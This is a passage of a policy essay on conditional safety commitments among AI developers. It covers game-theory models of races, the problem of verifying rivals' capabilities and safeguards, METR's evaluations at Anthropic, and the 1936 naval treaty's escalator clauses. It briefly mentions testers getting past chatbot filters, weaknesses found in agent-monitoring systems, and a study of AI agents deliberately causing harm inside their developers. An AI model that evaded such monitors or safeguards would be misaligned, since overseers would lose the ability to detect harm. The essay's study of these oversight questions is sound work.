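| Anthropic's lowering clause, October 2024 to version 2.2 | No | Partly; "equivalent" and "serious risk" are open to interpretation | Partly; it also covers rivals that have yet to release a model | None required | One careless rival can trigger it |
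| OpenAI's lowering clause, April 2025 | No | Better; OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" the facts | Mostly for released systems, much less for unreleased ones | None required | One careless rival can trigger it |
| Google DeepMind's general condition, February 2025 | Partly; it depends on other organizations adopting similar protocols | No | Outsiders can read a protocol but may not know whether a company follows it | Not stated | It refers to the field without naming its members |
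| Anthropic's lead clause, 2026 | No, but it needs no promise while rivals are far behind | Partly; Anthropic gives no figure for a significant lead | Poor; rivals' unreleased models matter most | The duty returns if a clear lead returns | Yes |
| Anthropic's matching clause, 2026 | No | Partly; much depends on what counts as a strong argument | Only if rivals disclose enough | The duty returns when the evidence does | Yes, every competitor with a highly capable model or close to one |

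Anthropic's matching clause comes closest to solving the collective action problem. Its main defect is that it applies only when a rival can already show strong safeguards, so two companies that are willing to restrain themselves but cannot yet show such safeguards cannot use it to bind each other. Anthropic hopes that other developers will also invest in "legible demonstrations" that they take safety seriously, which would make the clause more useful.

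Stop The AI Race wanted chief executives to promise a conditional pause. The promises would depend on one another and include every major lab, but the pledge does not define a credible pause, and no court would enforce it.

### What people do in experiments

Many people restrain themselves if others do, even without enforcement. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) tested this with 44 students in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid every member 0.4 tokens, so the group received 1.6 but the contributor lost 0.6. The students played only once, so they had no reason to cooperate for the sake of later rounds.

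Each student first chose a contribution, then filled in a table of how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. The table counted for one randomly chosen member of each group, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more if the others gave more. About a third were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that theories based on altruism predict that a person gives the same amount regardless of what others give, so ordinary altruism doesn't explain this pattern.

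The result offers some hope for conditional pledges, but less for those that require everyone to cooperate. If a third of people are free riders, only about a fifth of randomly formed groups of four would have no free riders ((2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20). Companies also answer to investors and may behave differently from students deciding what to do with a few tokens.

Economists have designed contracts for groups that face collective action problems. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) uses the example of a town that needs a dike against a flood. Someone who helps build a dike that is too low wastes effort worth 100. If everyone helps, each person gains 900, but a person who stays at home while the others build gains 950.

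Tabarrok separates the fear of wasting effort from the temptation to free ride. Suppose the mayor announces that work will start only if enough people volunteer. Volunteers no longer risk losing 100, but staying at home still yields 950, compared with 900 for volunteering. A lowering clause similarly reduces a developer's loss from restraining alone, but not its gain from racing past others.

If the mayor instead requires every resident to volunteer, a resident gains nothing by staying at home, because the town then builds no dike. Everyone volunteering becomes a stable outcome, but so does nobody volunteering. A resident who expects others to refuse has no reason to go to the town hall to volunteer, so if all residents expect this, nobody volunteers.

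In Tabarrok's solution, an organizer offers everyone a contract that requires a minimum number of acceptances. If too few people accept, the organizer pays those who did. If enough accept, they pay a fee smaller than the value of the good, and the organizer provides it. When the contract requires everybody, accepting is best whatever the others do. In an essay for Cato Unbound, *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), Tabarrok reported that an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas found that such contracts increased the provision of public goods.

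A similar payment would strengthen the contract between two developers. Signing and refusing both scored 1 if the rival refused. If a government or foundation promised to pay a signer the equivalent of 0.1 in that case, signing would score 1.1 and be strictly better than refusing. The sponsor would pay nothing if both signed.

The contract works less well when only each person knows how much they value the good. In one of Tabarrok's examples, each person values the good at a random amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. A profit-seeking organizer with a large group then does best by requiring about half the group to accept, and the contract succeeds only half the time. A pause that needs every leading developer would have a stricter requirement, since a single refusal would make it fail.

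Another design lets each participant choose its own condition. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) describes a system in which everyone sends a message of the form "I will contribute if at least *k* people contribute in total" and may revise it in later rounds. Participants can choose a *k* high enough that they never lose by contributing. Reischmann and Oechssler proved that if people choose only such safe messages and keep switching to better ones, every stable result is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

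In the earlier example, each of five developers has a safeguard that costs it $100 million and saves every developer $50 million. If everyone sets *k* at three, a developer that withdraws alone gains $200 million from the other four's safeguards, compared with $150 million if it contributes. If everyone sets *k* at five, one withdrawal stops all five safeguards, so each developer prefers to stay.

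An efficient result can still include a free rider. Suppose four developers set *k* at four and the fifth refuses. The four gain $100 million each and the fifth gains $200 million. None of the four can gain by withdrawing, since the others would stop too, and the fifth would be $50 million worse off if it joined. The result is Pareto efficient among the developers, but the public loses $250 million that a fifth safeguard would have saved.

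*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) compared conditional contributions with ordinary voluntary ones in a repeated laboratory game where each person could either contribute or not. Participants contributed more often under the conditional system, both when everyone valued the public good equally and when values differed and were private. However, the laboratory carried out participants' conditions automatically, whereas a developer that made a conditional promise to pause would still have to keep it.

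*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment that recreates the pressure of a race more directly. Participants responded to their opponent's last choice and to their own position in the race, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A small set of conditional strategies could reproduce these patterns.

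*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this kind and reports how frontier language models played it. A safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. Over nine rounds, a company advances 13.5 if it always plays unsafe, compared with 9 if it always plays safe. But every unsafe move raises the chance of the company losing everything it has earned. The language models played more extreme strategies than people did.

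In that game, a careless company endangers only itself. With advanced AI, it would also endanger its careful rivals, which gives a company less reason to restrain itself. If developers that fall behind behave like the human participants, they may not restrain themselves even when the leader does.

### Formal models of AI races

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, as described in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each company has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which measures its chance of avoiding disaster. Each company's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the company with the highest score wins the race. A disaster leaves every company with nothing.

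Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8, its rival has 0.5, and both care only about winning. The rival can score 0.5 by abandoning safety, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without risking defeat, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the two companies were equally capable, neither could choose any safety without that risk. This supports the reasoning behind a lead clause, since a bigger lead lets the leader be more cautious.

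Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can rise when companies know more about each other's capabilities. A company that knows it is in a close race will cut safety precautions, while one that is unsure may keep some. In their model, companies choose once and cannot respond to what rivals do, so they can use this knowledge to compete but not to cooperate.

*To regulate or not* (2019) adds the length of the race as a factor. Companies that follow safety procedures spend more and advance more slowly than those that ignore them. If winning takes few rounds of development, companies that ignore safety are bound to win. Short races also weaken conditional pledges, because a company that breaks its pledge faces its competitors' response for less time.

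*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make cooperation between developers easier. One is high trust, which corresponds to the probability *p* in the assurance game. The other four each change one of the scores. The table shows how much a half-point change in each score lowers the required value of *p* from the original 50%.

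| Factor | Change in the assurance game | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Restraint by both pays 3.5 instead of 3 | 40% |
| Low exposure | Restraining alone pays 0.5 instead of 0 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Racing past a restrained rival pays 1.5 instead of 2 | 40% |
| Shared downside | Racing by both pays 0.5 instead of 1 | 33% |

A lowering clause mainly affects exposure. It can't make joint restraint more profitable or joint racing more dangerous. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting mistaken beliefs, such as that developers can safely ignore safety risks. Correcting them could change how companies judge several of these scores at once.

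Recent models differ on whether a shared catastrophe would deter racing. A small addition to the prisoner's dilemma shows why. Suppose its scores are purely commercial, and that if either or both developers race, each suffers an expected loss of *L* from a possible catastrophe. Racing past a restrained rival then pays 4 − *L* instead of 4, so restraint is better if *L* is above 1. When *L* is 2, racing past a restrained rival pays 2, as in the assurance game. But if the rival races, a developer faces the loss whether or not it races too, and racing still pays 1 more than restraint. Restraint is therefore worth trying if *p*, the probability that the rival restrains itself, is above 1/*L*.

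A bigger shared danger therefore reduces how much developers need to trust each other. If *L* is 2, the rival must be at least 50% likely to restrain, and if *L* is 10, only 10%. But if a developer is certain that its rival will race, no danger is large enough to stop it from racing too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the winner gains a sizable advantage. Fear of coming second leads the players to deploy early, however large the catastrophe.

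This conclusion changes if a second racer makes catastrophe more likely, because a company then reduces the risk by stopping even when its rival does not. In the adjusted game, if the second racer adds more than 1 to the expected loss, restraint is the better choice even against a rival that is certain to race.

A company's choice may also affect what its rival does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that people who favor racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, then argues that they overestimate the benefits of racing and overlook that it makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between racing and pausing, and stresses that the leader may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the state behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

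*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) offers the most detailed treatment of conditional restraint. In its model, two firms can each advance their capabilities at any speed up to a maximum, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. When the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. "Pacing" means advancing together no faster than safety knowledge does. Unlike the companies in the 2016 model, these firms see each other's progress and can respond.

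The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, safety advances at half the maximum speed, and a firm gains proportionally twice as much from its own progress as it loses from its rival's. If the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5, firms cannot sustain pacing, because racing is more profitable even when both do it. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing can be stable, as in an assurance game. Above 1, pacing remains stable but a permanent race does not, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

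At a rate of 0.9, two firms that start level earn about 16% more by pacing than by racing. But if its rival will race regardless, a leader does slightly better by racing from the start, which earns 0.3448 in present value for each unit of its current profit rate, than by letting the rival catch up first, which earns 0.3396. Faster safety progress and greater patience make pacing easier to sustain. The model includes only the firms' own lost profits, so they may race even when the danger to everyone else is much larger than those losses.

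Hidden progress makes pacing harder. A firm that can hide its latest work for a time builds a lead before its rival reacts, and keeps that lead even if both race afterward. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the same example, assuming a constant rate of disaster whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety. The units of time are arbitrary.

| Rate of disaster | Longest concealment at which pacing survives |
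|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing fails even without concealment |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any length |

When the risk is higher, conditional restraint can work despite longer concealment, because a firm that races in secret also endangers its own profits. When the risk is only moderate, even a short period of concealment makes cheating worthwhile.

Transparency has the opposite effect here from the one Armstrong and colleagues found, because firms can respond to cheating and so benefit from learning about it early. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through outside evaluators who work inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, but left common limits on the pace of progress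 to later coordination. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such an unconditional promise can support conditional restraint, because a rival takes less risk by holding back if it can learn sooner whether Anthropic is racing.

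## How a developer could know that the condition is met

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm eventually sees how far its rival has progressed, but real developers can observe much less about their rivals. Depending on the clause, a developer may need to know what a rival's model can do, how strong the rival's safeguards are, or how soon the rival will reach a threshold.

| Type of term | The rival's capabilities | The rival's safeguards | The rival's timing |
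|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering clause | Whether its model has crossed a threshold | Whether they are weaker than the developer's own | Needed only if the clause covers rivals about to cross, as Anthropic's 2024 clause did |
| Matching clause | Whether its model is highly capable | Whether they contain catastrophic risk, and whether the developer's own are as good | Whether it will soon have such a model |
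| Lead clause | Whether its model is highly capable | Not needed | Whether it will soon have such a model |
| Relative threshold | How much its model already helps an attacker | Needed only so far as they block that help | Not needed |

To apply a lead clause, a developer has to forecast models that its rivals have not finished, but it does not have to judge their safeguards. OpenAI's lowering clause requires no forecast, but OpenAI has to compare its own safeguards with another company's.

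Williams and colleagues describe three steps in applying a lowering clause. The developer must establish that the rival's model has crossed a threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. As of October 2025, no company's framework explained how the company would carry out these steps.

### What outsiders can see

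How much a developer can find out depends mostly on how the rival uses its model.

| | Model with downloadable weights | Closed public model | Unreleased model used inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Anyone can test them, with or without the model's refusals | Outsiders can test whatever the filters let through | Outsiders know only what the company or an evaluator discloses |
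| Safeguards | Anyone can inspect the model's refusals and remove them | Outsiders can probe the filters, but see little of the monitoring or the security of the weights | Hidden |
| Time to the next threshold | Hidden, apart from past releases | Hidden, apart from past releases | Hidden, though this model is the best clue |

The condition is easier to check when the rival's model weights can be downloaded. The developer can run the same tests on that model as on its own, then remove its refusals to see what an attacker would get.

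A closed model is harder to judge because its filters interfere with testing. If a rival's chatbot refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether the model could do so without the filters. If the tester gets past the filters, that shows they can fail, but not whether the company would have noticed and closed the account. Williams and colleagues add that companies keep some safeguards private, and that different techniques can give equal protection, so a rival that lacks a particular filter may still be just as careful.

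A developer can be wrong even about its own safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A rival testing Anthropic's public products during those eleven months could not have discovered the gap.

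Outsiders usually learn about unreleased models only when the company chooses to tell them. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and had no plans to release it (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that its pace had not changed, apart from one jump. Anthropic's internal models rule out that conclusion. A competitor that relied on public releases to decide whether it had a clear lead over Anthropic could therefore have been badly wrong.

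Very capable models are hard to measure even with good access. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them, and said such judgments take longer as models approach a threshold. METR's best-known measure, the length of task a model can complete half the time, now has too few hard tasks. The Decoder reported that only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so METR gives no precise figures for models beyond that point.

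### How often a finding would be wrong

Suppose 10% of a developer's rivals have weaker safeguards than it does, and its check catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 20% of the rest. Out of 100 rivals, the check flags 8 of the 10 with weaker safeguards and 18 of the other 90. So 8 of the 26 flagged rivals, or about 31%, actually have weaker safeguards.

The check performs this badly because careful rivals are common in the example, so even a modest error rate produces many false flags. Reducing that rate helps a great deal:

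| Share of careful rivals wrongly flagged | Share of flagged rivals that are really weaker |
|---|---|
| 20% | 31% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 1% | 90% |

If half of all rivals were weaker, the original check would be right about 80% of the time. Nobody knows the true share, and it depends on the question being asked. Many companies probably have weaker safeguards than OpenAI, but far fewer also have a model as dangerous as Astra.

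False alarms also build up over time. If two developers review each other every quarter, they carry out 16 reviews in two years. If each review has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. Five developers that all review one another carry out 160 reviews, which makes a false alarm almost certain at the 5% rate and about 80% likely even at a 1% rate. These figures assume that errors are independent. If a developer repeats the same mistake every quarter, a false alarm will be less likely overall but harder to correct.

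A developer that lowers its safeguards by mistake is not required to restore them, and at the next review a rival may correctly find that the developer's safeguards are weaker.

Under Anthropic's matching clause, errors more often remove a duty that should exist. Suppose four close rivals are all careful, and Anthropic has a 90% chance of recognizing this for each one. It then has only about a 66% chance of recognizing it for all four (0.9⁴). In the remaining third of cases, the clause should require Anthropic to match its rivals, but it won't take effect because Anthropic will lack the evidence.

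### How much proof to ask for

OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" its rival's failings, while Anthropic's two delay clauses require "clear" or "strong" evidence. Neither company defines these words as probabilities. If rigorous confirmation meant 90% certainty, the check in the example would have to flag no more than about one careful rival in a hundred.

A higher standard of proof has opposite effects under the two companies' clauses. It protects the public under OpenAI's clause, because OpenAI needs proof before it may relax its safety requirements, but it makes a delay less likely under Anthropic's, because Anthropic has to delay only once there is proof. A policy with both kinds of clause would have to set a separate standard for each.

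For a lowering clause, the right standard depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let *K* be the burden of keeping a safeguard and *H* the expected harm from dropping it if the rival is careful. Assuming, generously, that dropping it does no harm if the rival is careless, the expected harm from dropping it is *H*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that the rival is careless. Dropping it is therefore worthwhile only if *q* is above 1 − *K*/*H*.

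For example, if the safeguard costs $10 million and prevents $90 million of harm, the developer should be about 89% sure that the condition is met before dropping the safeguard. But if only $14 million of that harm would fall on the developer, through lawsuits and lost customers, a developer that considered only its own losses would drop the safeguard once it was 29% sure. The unreliable check described earlier would be good enough for that developer, since the check's flags are right 31% of the time.

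A company could make this mistake even with an honest estimate of *q*. Williams and colleagues also expect estimates to be biased. Companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors', and either error makes a rival look weaker by comparison. Commercial pressure can strengthen both tendencies.

The developer also decides how many rivals to check. If it examines five careful companies and independently has a 20% chance of wrongly flagging each, the chance that it flags at least one is about 67%. A developer that wants to relax its safeguards can keep checking rivals until one appears to fail. Under a lead or matching clause, it can avoid a duty even more easily by not looking for evidence.

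No public case yet shows a developer misjudging a rival in this way, because no developer is known to have published such a finding. There is some evidence about how a company judges itself near a threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic's public Risk Report put the effect of AI on its research at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that Anthropic gave METR, in which the central estimate was just under two and the company added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

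Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since its best estimate was below two and it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But a competitor that read only the public version would have been much more certain than Anthropic was.

### What companies have let others test

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published the results. Williams and colleagues mention this exchange as the kind of collaboration that could support a finding about a competitor, but it would have supported only part of one. The companies relaxed some outer safeguards to let the tests run, so the results showed how the models behaved but gave less evidence of how well the finished products resisted misuse. The exchange also left out unreleased models, which matter most for a lead clause.

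Government institutes sell no products, so they are less likely to favor a convenient answer. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. Williams and colleagues cite that work as an example of comparing a model with the same company's earlier one, which does not show whether a rival is ahead. The institute has also proposed methods for evaluating safeguards, but Williams and colleagues found it unclear whether companies commonly use them. If an institute applied the same tests to every leading company's models, it could tell each company how its models compared with the others without revealing any company's secrets.

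METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 offers the best evidence on how much access a reviewer needs to reach a well-supported finding. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence of the overall risk because of its sample size and framing, and because people tend to misjudge such questions. Much of the other support came from internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had summarized but not published. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold them.

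For an October review of a different part of the August report, METR's staff read only Anthropic's internal version. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part but made no redactions.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a larger and much more detailed METR study of the pace of Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic could decline individual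 requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the speedup were close to 1.3 or 3 times. METR had the same access when it reviewed the August report's section on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

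The access allowed METR to offer its own estimate in November and say where it might disagree, whereas in May it could say only that Anthropic had not proved its case. Even so, the estimate ranged from well below the threshold rate of two to well above it. If skilled evaluators cannot settle the question after eleven weeks inside the company, a competitor working from outside is unlikely to find "clear evidence" either way.

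### How redactions hide what a competitor needs

METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz noted that the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

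Anthropic's reason is a good one, because details of how it trains models could help a less careful company catch up and make the race more dangerous. However, a competitor with a lead clause would need similar details. Suppose OpenAI had promised to delay while no rival was close to automating AI research. To know whether the promise applied, OpenAI would want to see Anthropic's forecasts for its next model, and to know how Anthropic was using computing power and what obstacles it had met. Those facts would also help OpenAI plan its own models, so Anthropic has a strong reason to keep them from OpenAI in particular.

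Publishing only the conclusion solves part of this problem. OpenAI doesn't need to know how Anthropic sped up its research, only whether Anthropic is close to the threshold. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who cannot see that evidence has to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

Publishing information about safeguards raises a different concern, because attackers would learn from it too. Anthropic would lose little commercially if OpenAI copied its monitoring, and a matching clause works better when companies can learn from each other. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons for keeping information private: some could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

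A lack of detail in public statements may be a bigger obstacle than secrecy. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that companies' statements about loss of control are too vague for anybody to verify. Cotra, who works at METR, wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more concrete evidence, even if some redactions are unavoidable. Researchers at AI companies already read competitors' safety reports to learn how they train and monitor models, but seldom find enough detail to copy the work. Companies have also tried to share evidence privately, but Cotra says this is very difficult for social and legal reasons. Developers therefore learn about their rivals mostly from what those rivals publish.

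### Remedies

Common measures of capability would at least let developers compare their models on the same scale. Anthropic tracks its progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On that measure, METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Such a difference in tuning would matter for a lead clause, because a rival whose models were more tuned to the benchmarks would look closer in capability than it was.

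A shared index would also need new, harder tasks every few months. It would cover only capability, so developers would need other methods to assess the strength of safeguards and the timing of the next model.

Developers could instead agree that a clause takes effect only when an independent body finds that its trigger has been met. In the earlier example, a second check with the same error rates would raise the share of flagged rivals that are actually weaker from 31% to 64%. If every quarterly alarm needed confirmation by an equally reliable second review, the chance of a false alarm in two years would fall from 56% to about 4%. However, the two checks together would catch only 64% of the weaker rivals, compared with 80% for one check. Under a lowering clause, missing a weaker rival mostly means that a developer keeps a safeguard it might have dropped.

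These gains depend on the two checks making different mistakes. An outside body that relies on the developer's evidence about its rival will tend to repeat the developer's errors. The outside body should collect its own evidence, preferably from the rival.

None of the published clauses requires an outside party to confirm that the condition is met. Anthropic's policy provides for external review of its Risk Reports, and the August report compared the company's risk with that of other developers' models. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of the August report but had not. Outside reviewers have so far concentrated on what Anthropic says about itself, so its judgments about competitors have received much less scrutiny.

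Evaluators who work inside several companies could gather the missing evidence. METR tried a version of this in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR studied whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that built them. It tested internal models and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to METR's announcement (backlist, *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*). Except where METR said otherwise, no other evidence important to its conclusions was redacted. This shows that four competitors will admit the same evaluator, at least for a study that does not assess which of them is ahead.

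METR has also tested the systems that two rivals use to monitor their own agents. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week test at Anthropic in March and another at OpenAI in October, both of which found new weaknesses. The tests were seven months apart and covered different systems, so they can't show which company is safer. A joint test on the same terms might show this, and would be close to what a developer would need to apply a matching clause.

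Staffing should not be the main obstacle. METR's autumn study took about 27 person-weeks, so repeating it at five companies every quarter would take around eleven full-time people. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. Access is also improving. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that by October, Anthropic had brought six METR employees into its offices and given them company equipment. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators or auditors.

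The terms of access would still have to change, because Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, and any company with that power could remove the finding its competitors most need. Companies could agree in advance on one question that the evaluator may always answer, such as whether any of them expects to cross a given threshold within six months. A yes or no would reveal something about the companies' plans, but much less than sharing their training data or forecasts would.

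An evaluator with access to several companies would also hold secrets worth stealing. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

Even a reliable answer would cover only the companies that took part. Anthropic's lead clause depends on every competitor, but METR's four-company study did not include xAI or any Chinese developer. For those companies, Anthropic would have to rely on public releases and whatever else they chose to disclose.

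## Conditional restraint in arms control and climate pledges

Governments have also had to decide how far to hold back when an important rival stays outside an agreement. Japan stayed outside in the naval talks of the 1930s, as France did during the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961. In the climate talks of 2009, the European Union (EU) offered a deeper emissions cut that depended on what other rich countries would do. In all three cases, governments tied their own limits to others' conduct, and the outcome is known.

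### Battleships and the naval treaty of 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. When the five powers met in London to replace the expiring naval treaties, Japan demanded a fleet as large as Britain's or America's and walked out when the others refused. Italy, then under sanctions for invading Abyssinia, helped draft the new treaty but did not sign it. On 25 March 1936, Britain, the United States and France signed the treaty, which limited the size and guns of each ship but not the number of ships.

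Two terms of the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, depended on countries outside it. One of them, Article 4, limited battleship guns to a calibre of 14 inches. If any of the five Washington powers had not agreed to that figure by the time the treaty took effect, or by 1 April 1937 at the latest, the limit would rise to 16 inches. The parties could tell whether this condition had been met without inspecting ships or judging a rival's intentions.

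Under Article 25, if a country outside the treaty authorized, built or acquired a ship that exceeded the limits, each signatory could exceed them too, as far as it thought its security required. It first had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why, consult them, and wait three months. Writers often call both Article 25 and the gun clause "the escalator clause". The historian Matthew Wright points out on the website Navy General Board that some standard works wrongly say the gun clause also raised the tonnage limit.

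The gun clause took effect on schedule. By early 1937, according to British instructions summarized in a State Department telegram, Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union had agreed to 14-inch guns, which left Japan as the only holdout. In *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*, the US secretary of state, Hull (1937), reported that Japan opposed any limit on the quality of ships without one on their quantity. Japan formally declined on 27 March, according to Hansard (1937), the record of the British Parliament. The Americans made a last appeal in June, described in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*. In July they announced that their two new battleships would carry 16-inch guns.

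Britain had pressed for the lower limit, largely to save money, and could not use the higher one. Heavy guns took so long to make that the Royal Navy had to order those for its 1937 battleships by late 1936, and Japanese diplomats would not reveal their answer before the deadline. Wright recounts that the Admiralty had hoped to give these three ships 16-inch guns, but it repeated the 14-inch design of the two ships in the 1936 program. The United States could switch to bigger guns because its schedule was later and its design had room for them.

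Winston Churchill, then a backbencher, told the Commons that nine 16-inch guns would fire a broadside nearly 50% heavier than nine 14-inch guns, according to Hansard (1937). The weight of similar shells grows with the cube of their diameter, and (16/14)³ is about 1.49. Britain's new ships had ten 14-inch guns each, so the difference was about a third. The government replied that a 35,000-ton ship with 16-inch guns would have to sacrifice speed, armor or the number of guns, so how much Britain lost is debatable.

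In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 1937), Lord Lloyd complained that escape clauses "do not operate in time", because a rival has already planned its ships before anybody can respond. Earl Stanhope, speaking for the government, conceded that Britain might lose some initiative but said its faster shipyards could make up much of the delay.

Parties to a conditional commitment need to know whether its condition is met before they have to make choices they can't reverse. A deadline of September 1936 would have let Britain choose its guns knowing which limit applied, even if Japan had stayed silent, because the clause treated silence as a refusal. An AI developer may face such a choice when it commits computing power to a large training run, months before it has a model to release.

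### From 35,000 to 45,000 tons

The limit on battleship size lasted a year longer than the limit on guns. In February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for information and assurances about its battleships, and Japan refused on 12 February. Japan's ambassador in London then asked what assurances would satisfy them. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* reports that British officials answered that Japan would have to say it was not building or planning ships over the limits, supply maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and give warning of any change. The figures could stay secret, but the three governments never got them.

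None of the three had proof that Japan was building larger ships. France said it had been unable to establish this with certainty. On 8 March, Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted there was "no completely convincing evidence" and called the use of Article 25 "open to serious objection". He still wanted to use Article 25 because Japan's refusal to provide information affected American security.

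Britain and the United States invoked the clause in notes published on 1 April, according to Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*. Britain reasoned that it had to treat the reports as substantially correct because Japan would not deny them. France did not invoke the clause and said it would keep to 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded it.

On 30 June, after three months of talks, the three signatories raised the limit to 45,000 tons and kept the maximum gun size at 16 inches. Britain had wanted a lower limit, partly because its home dockyards could not take the widest ships. Hansard (1938) records Britain's promise to build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being. Italy accepted the new limit in December.

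British and American officials were right to suspect that Japan had exceeded the limit, but they badly underestimated by how much. They had guessed at least 43,000 tons, while the battleship *Yamato*, laid down in November 1937, displaced more than 60,000 tons and had 18-inch guns. Their new limit did not match Japan's ships, but it restrained the signatories until war broke out in 1939. They had replaced the old limit with another one, whereas the clauses that let AI companies lower their safety commitments leave each company to decide alone how far to go.

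### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

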